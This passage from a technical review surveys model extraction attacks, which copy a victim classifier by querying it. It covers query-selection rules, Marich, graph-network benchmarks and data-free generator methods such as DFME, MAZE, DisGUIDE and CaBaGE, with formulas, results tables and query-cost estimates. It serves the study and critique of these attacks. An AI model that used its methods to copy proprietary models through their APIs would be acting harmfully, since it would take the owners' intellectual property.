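| Digits | 10,000 | 91.64 | 94.64 | 95.80 | 95.40 |
| Digits | 30,000 | 97.36 | 97.38 | 97.95 | 98.18 |
| Clothing | 10,000 | 62.36 | 71.18 | 71.37 | 73.51 |
| Clothing | 30,000 | 71.57 | 82.63 | 82.90 | 83.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75 | 63.36 | 64.20 | 61.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82 | 76.75 | 78.26 | 78.36 |
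| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 67.72 | 67.30 | 70.89 | 70.79 |
| Traffic signs | 30,000 | 83.84 | 85.49 | 85.93 | 86.71 |

Comparing each rule with a random draw on four victims at five budgets gives 20 comparisons per rule. The k-centre rule beat the random draw in 19 of them, the boundary rule and its combination with k-centre in 18 each, and entropy in 14. The gain depended heavily on the victim. K-centre's average gain over the five budgets was 9.9 percentage points on clothing, 3.3 on traffic signs, 1.2 on digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. Entropy's average gain was 7.7 points on clothing and practically zero on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

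Selection was more reliable on text. The victim models classified film reviews, news stories and questions, and the pool was about 89,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Entropy and k-centre each did worse than a random draw in only one of 20 comparisons.

The paper's headline improvement for images, 4.70 times, is over queries made of random pixels, not over a random draw from the pool. Nearly all of the improvement came from using real photographs. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 random-pixel images gave a fidelity of 10.6%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. A random draw of 30,000 photographs gave 76.82%, and the best selection rule gave 78.36%.

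### Marich: an objective and three filters

Entropy and k-centre are rules of thumb from active learning. In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) instead derived an objective from a definition of a good copy. They wanted the pairs of queries and predicted labels to have the same distribution for the surrogate as for the victim, whatever the source of the queries. They also wanted the surrogate's answers to carry as much information as possible about the victim's.

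The usual measure of the gap between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The usual measure of shared information is mutual information. Neither is easy to optimise directly, but Karmakar and Basu proved that the same expression bounds both. For queries Q, let

F = H(s(Q)) − E[ℓ(v(Q), s(Q))]

where H is the entropy of the surrogate's predictions, ℓ is the loss between the victim's answer and the surrogate's, and E is the average over the queries. For the surrogate that makes F largest,

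KL divergence ≤ −F, and mutual information ≥ F.

Raising F therefore pushes the divergence down and the shared information up. With the queries fixed, this amounts to ordinary training with a bonus for entropy. The attacker's remaining problem is to choose the queries, and Marich does this in rounds, passing the pool through three filters each time:

- **Entropy.** The attacker keeps the B inputs for which the surrogate's prediction has the highest entropy.
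- **Diversity of gradients.** For each of these inputs, the attacker computes the gradient of the entropy, which shows how the uncertainty would change if the input changed slightly. They sort the gradients into as many clusters as there are classes and keep a fraction γ₁ of the inputs, choosing those closest to the cluster centres. Inputs that are uncertain for the same reason should fall into the same cluster.
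- **Mismatch with the victim.** The attacker can't know where the two models disagree on an input that they haven't yet sent. They look instead at the inputs already queried, find those with the highest loss, and keep the fraction γ₂ of the remaining candidates that lie closest to them.

Only the inputs that pass all three filters go to the victim. If the first batch has n₀ inputs and there are T rounds, the total number of queries is

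n₀ + γ₁ · γ₂ · B · T

For instance, with a first batch of 300 queries, 500 candidates per round and both fractions set to one half, each round adds 125 queries, for a total of 1,550 after ten rounds. The entropy filter comes first because it takes the least computation and has to cover the whole pool.

The mismatch filter follows less directly from the objective than the derivation suggests. The loss enters F with a minus sign, so choosing queries to maximise F would, taken literally, favour inputs on which the two models already agree. Marich instead chooses the inputs on which they disagree most. Karmakar and Basu argue that training on these inputs forces the models to agree more widely. This is plausible, but it concerns the next round of training and doesn't follow from the bounds.

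They tested Marich on four kinds of victim, all returning hard labels, with pools that differed from the victims' training data. Two victims recognised MNIST digits, one by logistic regression and one with a convolutional network (CNN). A ResNet, a deeper convolutional network, classified CIFAR-10 images, and BERT, a pretrained language model, sorted BBC news stories by topic. The competitors were k-centre, entropy, margin sampling, least confidence (which picks the inputs whose top class has the lowest probability) and a random draw, all with the same number of queries. The results in the paper's main table are accuracies in percent:

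| Victim | Pool | Queries | Victim | Marich | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 90.82 | 73.98 | 52.60 |
| Logistic regression, digits | CIFAR-10 | 959 | 90.82 | 81.06 | 77.93 |
| CNN, digits | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 94.83 | 86.83 | 82.51 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 91.82 | 56.11 | 40.66 |
| BERT, BBC news | Other news stories | 1,070 | 98.65 | 87.01 | 76.41 |

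Marich beat the best competitor in every row by 3 to 21 points, and so beat the random draw, which was one of the competitors, by at least as much. In the two cases where the main paper plots the KL divergence, Marich's surrogates were also two to four times closer to the victim than the others.

The surrogates were also useful substitutes for the victims in membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the victim's training data. The attack guessed correctly in 84% to 96% of cases when run on Marich's surrogates and in 88% to 99% when run on the victims themselves. For the digit CNN, the best competitor's surrogate worked slightly better than Marich's.

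Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text gives 86.83% for the surrogate trained with the CIFAR-10 pool, but the table gives 81.06%. For BERT, the text gives 474 queries and 85.45%, but the table gives 1,070 queries and 87.01%. The abstract's claim that Marich reaches up to 95% of the victim's accuracy depends on the 86.83% figure. With the table's figures, the highest ratio is about 92%.

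Karmakar and Basu also describe Marich as more efficient than earlier active learning attacks because those start at 10,000 queries, but 10,000 was only the smallest budget that Pal and colleagues tested. Karmakar and Basu attribute the lack of a direct comparison between Marich and ActiveThief to ActiveThief's need for soft labels, although its main experiments in the 2019 preprint used hard labels. When Pal and colleagues sent 10,000 random ImageNet photographs to their CIFAR-10 victim, fidelity was 63.75%. Marich selected 8,429 photographs and reached an accuracy of 56.11%. The victims, surrogates and measures all differ, so these results don't show that Marich is worse than random selection, but they do show that the set-up can matter more than the selection rule.

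### Twelve attacks on graph networks under equal budgets

*GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve extraction attacks from several earlier papers on the same ten public graphs. The victims were graph neural networks, which classify each node of a network, such as a paper in a citation network, from its own features and those of its neighbours. The benchmark tested the attacks at five query levels, from 5% to 100% of the full budget, and gave every attack the same number of queries at a given level.

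Six of the attacks, numbered MEA0 to MEA5 in the benchmark, are fairly simple methods from a single earlier study. Their fidelity rose quickly, then levelled off. Zhao and colleagues say this happened at about half of the full budget in one passage and at a quarter in another. At medium budgets, the strongest attacks exceeded 90% fidelity on most of the graphs. An attacker who used the full budget there would have wasted at least half of it.

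CEGA, the most deliberately selective of the twelve attacks, chooses nodes by their entropy, their centrality in the graph, and the surrogate's predictions in earlier rounds. *CEGA* (2025), which introduced the method, claims better results than existing methods under tight budgets. The benchmark, which shares two authors with that paper, partly confirms this. CEGA was the most sample-efficient attack on homophilic graphs, where linked nodes usually belong to the same class. The benchmark measured sample efficiency by the budget an attack needs to reach 90% of its own best fidelity, so an attack can rank well even if its best fidelity is low.

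On Computers, a graph of products that people buy together, CEGA did badly. The fidelity of a selection of attacks there, in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs, was:

| Attack | 5% of full budget | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEA0 | 51.0 ± 7.0 | 67.3 ± 3.1 | 80.5 ± 4.6 |
| MEA4 | 38.4 ± 13.4 | 37.9 ± 12.6 | 83.7 ± 4.3 |
| CEGA | 36.0 ± 25.0 | 36.7 ± 23.0 | 54.1 ± 33.4 |
| AdvMEA | 35.5 ± 17.8 | 25.7 ± 24.7 | 22.8 ± 11.8 |

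With the full budget, CEGA did about as well on average as MEA0 with a twentieth of it, and CEGA's results varied enormously from run to run. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the graph's many links, about 37 per product on average, which interfere with a selection rule that relies on centrality.

AdvMEA, which also adapts its queries as it goes, got worse as its budget grew. It also did badly on other graphs, such as RomanEmpire, where linked nodes mostly belong to different classes. There it reached 21.9% fidelity, compared with 77% for the strongest attacks. Zhao and colleagues concluded that its way of making queries assumes that neighbours share a class. A selection rule involves more assumptions about the data than a random draw does, and an attacker who can't see the victim's training data has little means of checking them.

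CEGA, MEA0, MEA3 and MEA5 all reached high fidelity on the three graphs that Zhao and colleagues added to test larger and less homophilic networks. CEGA took one to four minutes to run, only slightly longer than the simple attacks. None of the twelve attacks is labelled as a random draw from the pool, so the benchmark can't show how often selection beats random sampling. Query counts are also harder to interpret on graphs, because the answer for one node depends on its neighbours and the attacks differ in how much of the graph they have access to.

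### Where selection goes wrong

Every rule that relies on the surrogate's predictions works poorly at the start, when the surrogate has learned from only a few answers and its uncertainty estimates are unreliable. *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) shows this effect in models of blood flow, not in extraction. Choosing examples at random improved the model most with 4, 8, 16 and 32 training examples, but the selection rules were significantly better with 64 and 128. The best rule did as well with 64 examples as the other strategies did with 128.

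ActiveThief's traffic-sign results fit this pattern. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the first batch contained 1,000 images, or about 23 for each of the 43 signs if the victim's answers were spread evenly. Entropy selection did worse than random selection at 10,000 queries and again at 15,000, by 3.8 points, but better at every larger budget. On CIFAR-10, however, it also did worse at 25,000 and 30,000, so a poor start can't be the whole explanation.

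An uneven first batch can also leave out a class. The surrogate then gives that class almost no probability for any input. Neither entropy nor k-centre would steer queries towards it, since both use only the surrogate's probabilities. Sending real photographs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When Pal and colleagues sent images of random pixels, the digit classifier labelled most of them 6 and the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled most of them frogs, while some classes hardly ever came up.

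A batch can also contain many similar queries. The entropy rule scores each input separately, so if the pool contains 200 near-identical pictures and one scores highly, the other 199 will too. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stealing Attack against Graph Classification with Authenticity, Uncertainty and Diversity*, point out that this problem can grow during an attack. Their attack alters real graphs to make the surrogate's predictions less certain, but as the surrogate stabilises, the altered graphs become more alike and waste queries. They therefore added a step that mixes parts of different graphs and doesn't depend on the surrogate. The k-centre rule and Marich's clustering also keep queries varied when the attacker selects from a pool.

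Smaller batches are another remedy, because the attacker can train the surrogate on each batch before choosing the next. Pal and colleagues doubled the number of rounds from ten to twenty while keeping the budget at 10,000 queries. Fidelity rose from 73.51% to 78.84% on clothing and by about one point on digits, but by less than a tenth of a point on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

Finally, uncertain inputs may be uninformative. In ordinary active learning, an input can be hard because its label is wrong or because the data don't determine the answer. *Smart Cuts* (2025), a study of models that detect software vulnerabilities, removed such hard-to-learn examples before selection. This improved results by 8.23% over selection with an uncertainty score alone, although not at every budget. When the aim of extraction is fidelity, irrelevant inputs are a bigger problem than wrong labels, because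 the victim's answer is correct by definition. For example, image C in the earlier example might be a photograph of a bridge sent to a classifier of handwritten digits. The victim will still output a digit, but the answer may teach the surrogate little about how the victim classifies real digits.

### How many queries selection saves

The figures from Pal and colleagues allow an estimate of the saving, by asking how many queries the k-centre rule needs to match the fidelity of a larger random draw. Interpolating between the budgets they tested gives:

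| Victim's task | To match 20,000 random queries | To match 30,000 random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16,000 | 23,000 |
| Clothing | under 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16,000 | 28,000 |
| Traffic signs | 14,000 | 21,000 |

Compared with 30,000 random queries, the saving is about 7% on CIFAR-10, two thirds on clothing, and between a fifth and a third on the other two. These estimates are rough because the paper gives only one fidelity figure for each combination, and the figures vary by a couple of points for no obvious reason. On clothing, for example, the k-centre surrogate's fidelity fell from 81.21% to 79.46% between 20,000 and 25,000 queries. The average advantage of one point on CIFAR-10 could therefore be due to chance.

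Even the threefold saving on clothing is much smaller than what chosen queries achieve on linear classifiers. Choosing queries can also help less than getting a different kind of answer from the victim. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries, the best selection rule improved on a random draw by less than half a point, while getting soft labels instead of hard ones raised fidelity by 13 points.

Marich's advantage is harder to express in queries, because the main table in Karmakar and Basu compares the methods at only one query budget for each combination of victim and pool. A lead of 21 points might mean thousands fewer queries or a few hundred fewer, depending on how quickly the other methods were still improving at that budget.

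The favourable comparisons also come mostly from the inventors of the methods, who chose the victims, pools and settings. GraphIP-Bench tested all its attacks on equal terms, but it shares two authors with CEGA, so it isn't independent either. Even so, it found that CEGA did very well on some graphs and failed on another. Outside extraction, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an uncertainty-based rule with random selection, at equal budgets, for teaching language models which of two answers people prefer, and found random selection hard to beat. One explanation it considers is that modern pretrained models already produce varied and relevant candidates, leaving a selection rule little to add. If the same holds for extraction, selection should matter most when the pool is a poor match for the victim's task. The large gain on clothing, with a pool of general photographs, is consistent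 with that, but the small gain on CIFAR-10 with the same pool shows that the match can't be judged from the pool alone.

Where selection works, it saves little money on a small classifier. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, matching the random draw on traffic signs would have cost $10.50 instead of $15, but it would have taken ten extra training runs. Needing fewer queries matters more when the provider limits the number of requests or charges much more for each one.

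## Generating queries when no real data are at hand

Selection rules need a pool of inputs to select from, and a pool too unlike the training data produces an inaccurate surrogate. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) used several pools to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes but comes from the same larger collection of photographs, gave a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. An attacker who wants to copy a model trained on rare or private data may have no pool closer to that data than these last two were to CIFAR-10.

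Images of random pixels take almost no effort to make and work on easy tasks. Truong and colleagues used them to copy a house-number classifier with over 84% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, copies trained on them did no better than guessing, both in *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and in earlier work by Pal and colleagues. Truong's and Kariyappa's teams therefore each trained a second network, called a generator, to produce more useful inputs.

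### A generator and a surrogate with opposite aims

The two attacks, DFME (short for data-free model extraction) and MAZE, repeat the same four steps until the query budget runs out:

1. The attacker draws a list of random numbers z, and the generator G turns it into an image x = G(z).
2. The victim and the surrogate both classify x.
3. The attacker adjusts the surrogate so that its answer moves closer to the victim's.
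4. The attacker adjusts the generator so that it produces images on which the two answers differ more.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

min over s, max over G, of E[ℓ(v(G(z)), s(G(z)))]

where ℓ is again the loss and E is the average over the random numbers.

The arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Data-free extraction has no real images to imitate, so the generator is trained only to make images that the surrogate gets wrong. These images needn't be realistic, and they change as the surrogate improves. The entropy rule for pools has a similar purpose, but a generator isn't limited to images already collected.

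### The cost of a hidden gradient

The attacker can train the surrogate in the usual way, because they know its parameters and can treat the victim's answer as fixed. Training the generator is harder because it requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which depends on how the victim's answer changes with the image. Without the victim's parameters, the attacker has to estimate this gradient from extra queries, as in the attacks on ReLU networks.

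DFME and MAZE both do this with forward differences. The attacker moves the image a tiny distance ε in a random direction u, which changes all the pixels at once, and measures the new loss. With m directions, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (d/m) · Σ [(ℓ(x + ε·uᵢ) − ℓ(x)) / ε] · uᵢ

where d is the number of values in the image, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If a step of 0.001 raises the loss from 0.5000 to 0.5004, for instance, the slope in that direction is 0.4. Each image takes m + 1 queries, one for the image itself and one for each direction. The attacker then works back from the pixels to the generator's parameters without further queries. Estimating a slope for each of the generator's millions of parameters would have been far more expensive.

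Suppose each round updates the generator n_G times and the surrogate n_S times, on batches of B images. It then takes

B · (n_G · (m + 1) + n_S)

queries. MAZE used batches of 128, one generator update, five surrogate updates and ten directions, which comes to 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries per round. Eleven of every sixteen queries went to the generator, so only about 9.4 million of its 30 million queries trained the surrogate. DFME used a single direction and spent two of every seven queries on the generator.

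Testing one direction out of 3,072 shows little more than whether the loss rises or falls in that direction, but this was enough for DFME. It reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate half the time, accuracy never passed 20%. Unlike DFME, MAZE worked better on CIFAR-10 with ten directions than with one or twenty, so the best number of directions depends on the rest of the method.

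The choice of loss also affected accuracy. MAZE used the KL divergence, whose gradient shrinks as the surrogate approaches the victim, leaving the generator with little to learn from. Truong and colleagues instead summed the absolute differences between the surrogate's and victim's logits, which raised DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%. Their victim returned probabilities, not logits, but the logarithm of a probability differs from the logit by the same amount for every class. Since the victim's logits averaged almost exactly zero, subtracting the mean of the logarithms from each one recovered the logits. Without this correction, accuracy was 73.2%.

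MAZE's own contribution to saving queries was experience replay, in which the surrogate trains again on stored queries and answers from earlier rounds. Replay takes computing time but no queries, and it improved accuracy by 7.3% on average. The main results, all with soft labels, were:

| Attack | Victim's task | Queries | Victim's accuracy (%) | Surrogate's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | House numbers | 2 million | 96.2 | 95.2 |
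| DFME | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| MAZE | House numbers | 30 million | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| MAZE | Clothing | 30 million | 91.0 | 82.9 |
| MAZE | Traffic signs | 30 million | 97.4 | 88.3 |
| MAZE | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 92.3 | 89.9 |

These figures may overstate how well the methods work. After MAZE's authors declined to share their code, Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce its CIFAR-10 result from its description and reached at most 45.6% with 20 million queries. They also note that their own query budgets exclude the queries used to find good settings, to which accuracy can be sensitive. A real attacker without data would have no test images for comparing settings.

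Even a few real images help. Kariyappa and colleagues gave a version of MAZE 100 examples from the victim's training data so the generator could learn to produce similar images. The surrogates reached 97% to 100% of the victim's accuracy with 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

### Two surrogates instead of an estimated gradient

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) trains the generator without querying the victim. The attacker trains two surrogates on the same queries and answers, starting from different random parameters. If the surrogates give different answers for an image, at least one of them differs from the victim and can learn from the victim's answer. The attacker therefore trains the generator to produce images on which the surrogates disagree. Since the attacker has both surrogates' parameters, it can compute the exact gradient without querying the victim.

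The generator's loss, which training makes as small as possible, has two parts:

L_G = L_D + λ · L_div

The first part rewards disagreement. Let a₁ᵢₖ and a₂ᵢₖ be the probabilities that the two surrogates give to class k for image i. Up to a constant factor,

L_D = −Σᵢ Σₖ S(a₁ᵢₖ, a₂ᵢₖ)

where S is the standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the gap between them. Suppose one surrogate gives an image 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the other gives it 0.2 and 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.35 for each class, so the image contributes −0.70. If the second surrogate had given 0.8 and 0.2, the image would have contributed only −0.10. Training pushes the generator towards images of the first kind.

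The second part prevents the generator from producing images of only one class. If ωₖ is the average probability of class k over the whole batch and both surrogates, then

L_div = Σₖ ωₖ ln ωₖ

This is zero when the surrogates put every image in the same class, and −2.30 when they spread the images evenly over ten classes. Rosenthal and colleagues took this term from DFMS, a 2022 method that also works with hard labels, and set λ to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100.

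In each round, DisGUIDE trains the generator on one batch, then sends one new batch to the victim and trains both surrogates on the victim's outputs. The surrogates also train on three batches from a store of up to a million earlier queries. For the final prediction, DisGUIDE averages the two surrogates' probabilities, a simple form of voting. It works with hard labels because, unlike forward differences, it doesn't have to detect tiny changes in the victim's scores.

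DFMS was the best earlier method in all three comparisons below. The accuracies are in percent.

| Victim's task | Answers | Queries | DFMS | DisGUIDE | Queries DisGUIDE needed to match DFMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | soft | 20 million | 91.24 | 94.02 | 7.0 million |
| CIFAR-10 | hard | 8 million | 84.51 | 87.93 | 4.0 million |
| CIFAR-100 | hard | 10 million | 43.56 | 62.04 | 3.9 million |

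DisGUIDE used 65%, 50% and 61% fewer queries in these three cases. It also matched DFME's 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 3.1 million queries instead of 20 million. With soft labels on CIFAR-100, where there was no earlier result for comparison, it reached 69.47% accuracy, compared with the victim model's 77.52%.

The savings somewhat overstate DisGUIDE's advantage, because they compare the number of queries it needed to reach a given accuracy with the other method's entire budget. A method's last few million queries often add little accuracy. DFME, for example, was within about three points of its final accuracy at half its budget. Even so, DisGUIDE's accuracy rose steeply over the first 2 million queries, while DFME took about 6 million to reach a reasonable level.

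Two surrogates can also agree on a wrong answer, and training then doesn't push the generator to produce the images that would reveal the error. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that training could get stuck this way, although it didn't in their experiments.

Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, used the same idea and gave a mathematical reason for it. By the triangle inequality,

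‖s₁(x) − s₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖s₁(x) − v(x)‖ + ‖s₂(x) − v(x)‖

so the distance between the surrogates is a lower bound on their combined distance from the victim. An image on which the surrogates are far apart must also be one on which they match the victim badly. The resulting gradients were closer to the true ones than DFME's estimates, and the method avoids the two queries in seven that DFME spends on its generator.

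Unlike DisGUIDE, their version has no term for class diversity. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels and 20 million queries, replacing DFME's estimate with a second surrogate raised accuracy from 88.10% to 91.34%, about half of the improvement that DisGUIDE achieved. On CIFAR-100, their version reached 45.32% with soft labels and 9.77% with hard ones, far below what DisGUIDE reached with half as many queries. Beetham and colleagues attribute the difficulty with many classes to the missing diversity term. Replay may also account for some of the difference.

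### CaBaGE

The same group extended DisGUIDE in 2024. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, in *CaBaGE*, kept the two surrogates and the generator's loss but changed how the attacker produces, chooses and reuses queries:

- **Replay of hard examples.** The attacker stores past queries in a separate memory for each class and draws equally from all of them. When a memory is full, new examples tend to replace those that the surrogates find easy.
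- **Several generators.** Eight generators each produce an eighth of every batch. If one of them starts producing nothing but frogs, the others can make up for it. The batch stays the same size, so eight generators take about as long to run as one.
- **Filtering before querying.** The generators produce 1,000 images, of which the attacker sends 250. The surrogates sort the images into classes, and the attacker takes those with the most disagreement from each class. If a class has too few images, half of the replacements are the remaining images with the most disagreement and half are random.

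The filter is a version of the selection loop for real photographs, applied to a pool that the attacker generates afresh each time.

With CaBaGE, the attacker also doesn't need to know how many classes the victim has. Whenever the victim returns a new label, the attacker adds an output for it to both surrogates. The weight of the diversity term, λ = 4/(10 + K), shrinks as the number of known classes K grows. Beetham and colleagues had already tried extraction with an unknown number of classes, which the paper presents as a new setting. With hard labels, their method reached 74.95% on CIFAR-10 when the number of classes was unknown and 78.72% when it was known.

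With large budgets, CaBaGE improved on DisGUIDE mainly on CIFAR-100. The victim's accuracy was 95.54% on CIFAR-10 and 77.52% on CIFAR-100.

| Victim's task | Answers | Queries | DisGUIDE (%) | CaBaGE (%) | Queries CaBaGE needed to match DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | soft | 20 million | 94.02 | 94.36 | 16.0 million |
| CIFAR-10 | hard | 8 million | 87.93 | 89.28 | 6.3 million |
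| CIFAR-100 | soft | 10 million | 69.47 | 75.96 | 2.4 million |
| CIFAR-100 | hard | 10 million | 58.72 | 64.45 | 6.1 million |

The largest saving, 76%, was on CIFAR-100 with soft labels. Fidelity there rose from 77.64% to 89.56%.

Rosenthal and colleagues also tested budgets of 25,000 to 2 million queries. CaBaGE had the highest accuracy in all 17 combinations of task and victim, but its surrogates were often poor. With 25,000 queries, its copy of a small digit classifier reached 94.49% accuracy. With 250,000 queries, its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached only 26.03%, compared with the victim's 93.85%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its copy reached 15.36% with 2 million queries, compared with the victim's 59.28%.

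Some of CaBaGE's lead at these budgets came from training longer on stored answers. It ran twelve replay batches per round, while DisGUIDE ran three. When DisGUIDE also ran twelve, its accuracy against a digit classifier rose from 18.11% to 74.10%, compared with about 86% for CaBaGE. With equal replay, CaBaGE was significantly better in 10 of 13 combinations and significantly worse in one.

They also added the three changes one at a time. Adding the new replay memory raised average accuracy in 11 of the 17 combinations tested and lowered it in 6. Adding the eight generators raised it in 14 and lowered it in 3. Adding the filter raised it in 8 and lowered it in 9, although the paper concludes that every component improves accuracy. The paper also reports that the filter generally made results more consistent from run to run. As with real photographs, having good images available seems to matter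 more than choosing among them.

The same tests uncovered a counting problem in IDEAL, a 2023 method designed for small budgets. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, IDEAL's published code sends the victim shifted and mirrored versions of each image but counts them all as one query. Each CIFAR image has 162 possible versions. With one query per image, IDEAL's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 victim was 20.40%.

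### Images from a pretrained generator

A generator that starts from random parameters uses up the attacker's queries while it is trained to produce useful images. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, instead used Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes realistic images from text descriptions. They prompted it with the names of the victim's classes to generate 200,000 images per task, and trained a surrogate on these images with the class names as labels. They then sent a small, balanced sample to the victim, once per image, and continued training the surrogate on the victim's hard labels.

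On CIFAR-10, a model extracted with 5,000 queries reached 81.51% accuracy, compared with the victim's 93.92%. DisGUIDE and four other data-free methods reached no more than 12.57% with the same number of queries. This comparison is weak evidence about those methods because they need millions of queries to train their generators.

Most of what these surrogates could do came from Stable Diffusion, so it is also doubtful how much of the result is extraction. Before it queried the victim, the surrogate was already 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the first 5,000 queries added about one point, and 200,000 queries raised accuracy to 87.86%. On ten ImageNet classes, the surrogate reached a reported accuracy of 73.64% with only 30 queries, or three per class.

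Training only on the victim's answers, without the first stage, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47.9%. With the first stage included, using soft labels from the victim instead of hard labels raised accuracy at 5,000 queries to 88.8%.

Shi and colleagues call the method data-free because the attacker collects no real images. It doesn't meet the stricter definition in the CaBaGE paper, where the attacker knows only the input format and the general task, because the attacker has to know the class names and Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous collection of real images. The method is better understood as a way of creating a pool of images. It should work well for frogs and lorries, which are common in large collections of real images, and worse for a private classification whose categories have no public pictures or meaningful names.

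### Millions of queries against thousands

Attacks with a pool of real photographs typically use between 1,000 and 50,000 queries, while the successful data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 use between 3 million and 30 million. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the difference in money is large:

| Source of queries for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier | Answers | Queries | Victim (%) | Surrogate (%) | Price |
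|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion images | hard | 5,000 | 93.92 | 81.51 | $2.50 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | soft | 50,000 | 92.26 | 82.56 | $25 |
| CaBaGE | hard | 8 million | 95.54 | 89.28 | $4,000 |
| DisGUIDE | soft | 20 million | 95.54 | 94.02 | $10,000 |
| CaBaGE | soft | 20 million | 95.54 | 94.36 | $10,000 |
| MAZE | soft | 30 million | 92.26 | 89.85 | $15,000 |

The row for CIFAR-100 photographs comes from Kariyappa and colleagues, who ran Knockoff Nets against the same victim as MAZE. MAZE scored about seven points higher than Knockoff Nets but used 600 times as many queries. At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per query, 20 million queries would cost $2,000. The DisGUIDE paper, also using 2016 prices, estimates up to $100,000. Sent one after another at 100 milliseconds each, 20 million queries would take 23 days, which gives a provider time to notice that the images show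 nothing recognizable.

Data-free attacks can beat a pool at these budgets when the pool is unsuitable. When Kariyappa and colleagues sent handwritten digits to a clothing classifier, the surrogate was 47.26% accurate, compared with 82.9% for MAZE. At small budgets, real photographs work far better than generated images if they are at all relevant. Pal and colleagues sent 30,000 random photographs to their CIFAR-10 victim and achieved a fidelity about 50 points higher than the accuracy CaBaGE reached with 250,000 generated images.

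All the victim models in these experiments also classified small images or a few ImageNet classes, and an attacker could train such models from public data for much less than $10,000. Data-free extraction would be most valuable against models trained on data that nobody else has. Beetham and colleagues considered current methods very limited in scaling to such problems.

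## Learning more from each answer

An attacker can also reduce the number of queries by learning more from each answer. Jagielski and colleagues, for example, raised a surrogate's accuracy from 53% to 88% using the same 250 queries. Most such gains depend on something the attacker already has, such as a pretrained network or a large set of unlabelled images, so it can be hard to tell how much a surrogate has learned from the victim model.

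### When soft labels help

How much soft labels improve on hard ones depends on what the attacker sends. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, compared the two on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their attacker held some of the victim's own training images and filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with other images. The surrogate's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Share of victim's training images held | Other queries | Hard labels | Soft labels |
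|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | random images | 26.43 | 47.24 |
| 1% | photographs of house numbers | 68.14 | 75.33 |
| 10% | random images | 81.31 | 82.56 |

Soft labels, hard labels and the dataset's true labels gave nearly the same accuracy when the attacker sent only images from the victim's training set. Soft labels helped a little when the attacker held only 5% of the set. The choice of label probably matters little here because a well-trained classifier gives almost all the probability to the right class on its own training images, so the other scores add little information. For an unrelated image, the top class is fairly arbitrary, and the full list of probabilities reveals more about the victim's decision boundaries.

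This would explain the larger gains in other studies. Pal and colleagues, who gained 13 points from soft labels, queried their CIFAR-10 classifier with general photographs. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviews 44 papers on copying image classifiers and reports that soft labels did better than hard ones in every paper that compared them. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, for example, 100,000 images from outside the victim's task gave 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with soft labels and 53.6% with hard ones.

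### Pretraining and architecture

Oliynyk and colleagues also ran their own experiment, using only hard labels. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers as victims: SimpleNet, a small network with 91.76% accuracy; a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with 93.61%; and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, with 97.14%. They tested 180 attacks on each victim, combining three surrogate architectures, three image sources, five budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries, and four ways of choosing or altering the queries. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself, CINIC-10 (a harder dataset with the same ten classes) or Stable Diffusion.

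Each row of the table shows how much a single change altered fidelity, in percentage points. The victim is the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, except in the last row. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the surrogate is a pretrained ResNet-18 and the images come from CIFAR-10.

| Change | 1,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate: SimpleNet from scratch → pretrained ResNet-18 | +31.5 | +2.0 |
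| Surrogate: pretrained ResNet-18 → pretrained ResNet-34 | −3.8 | +0.1 |
| Images: Stable Diffusion → CIFAR-10 | +16.2 | +16.1 |
| Images: CINIC-10 → CIFAR-10 | +11.0 | +3.8 |
| Selection from Stable Diffusion images: random → active learning | +1.9 | not applicable |
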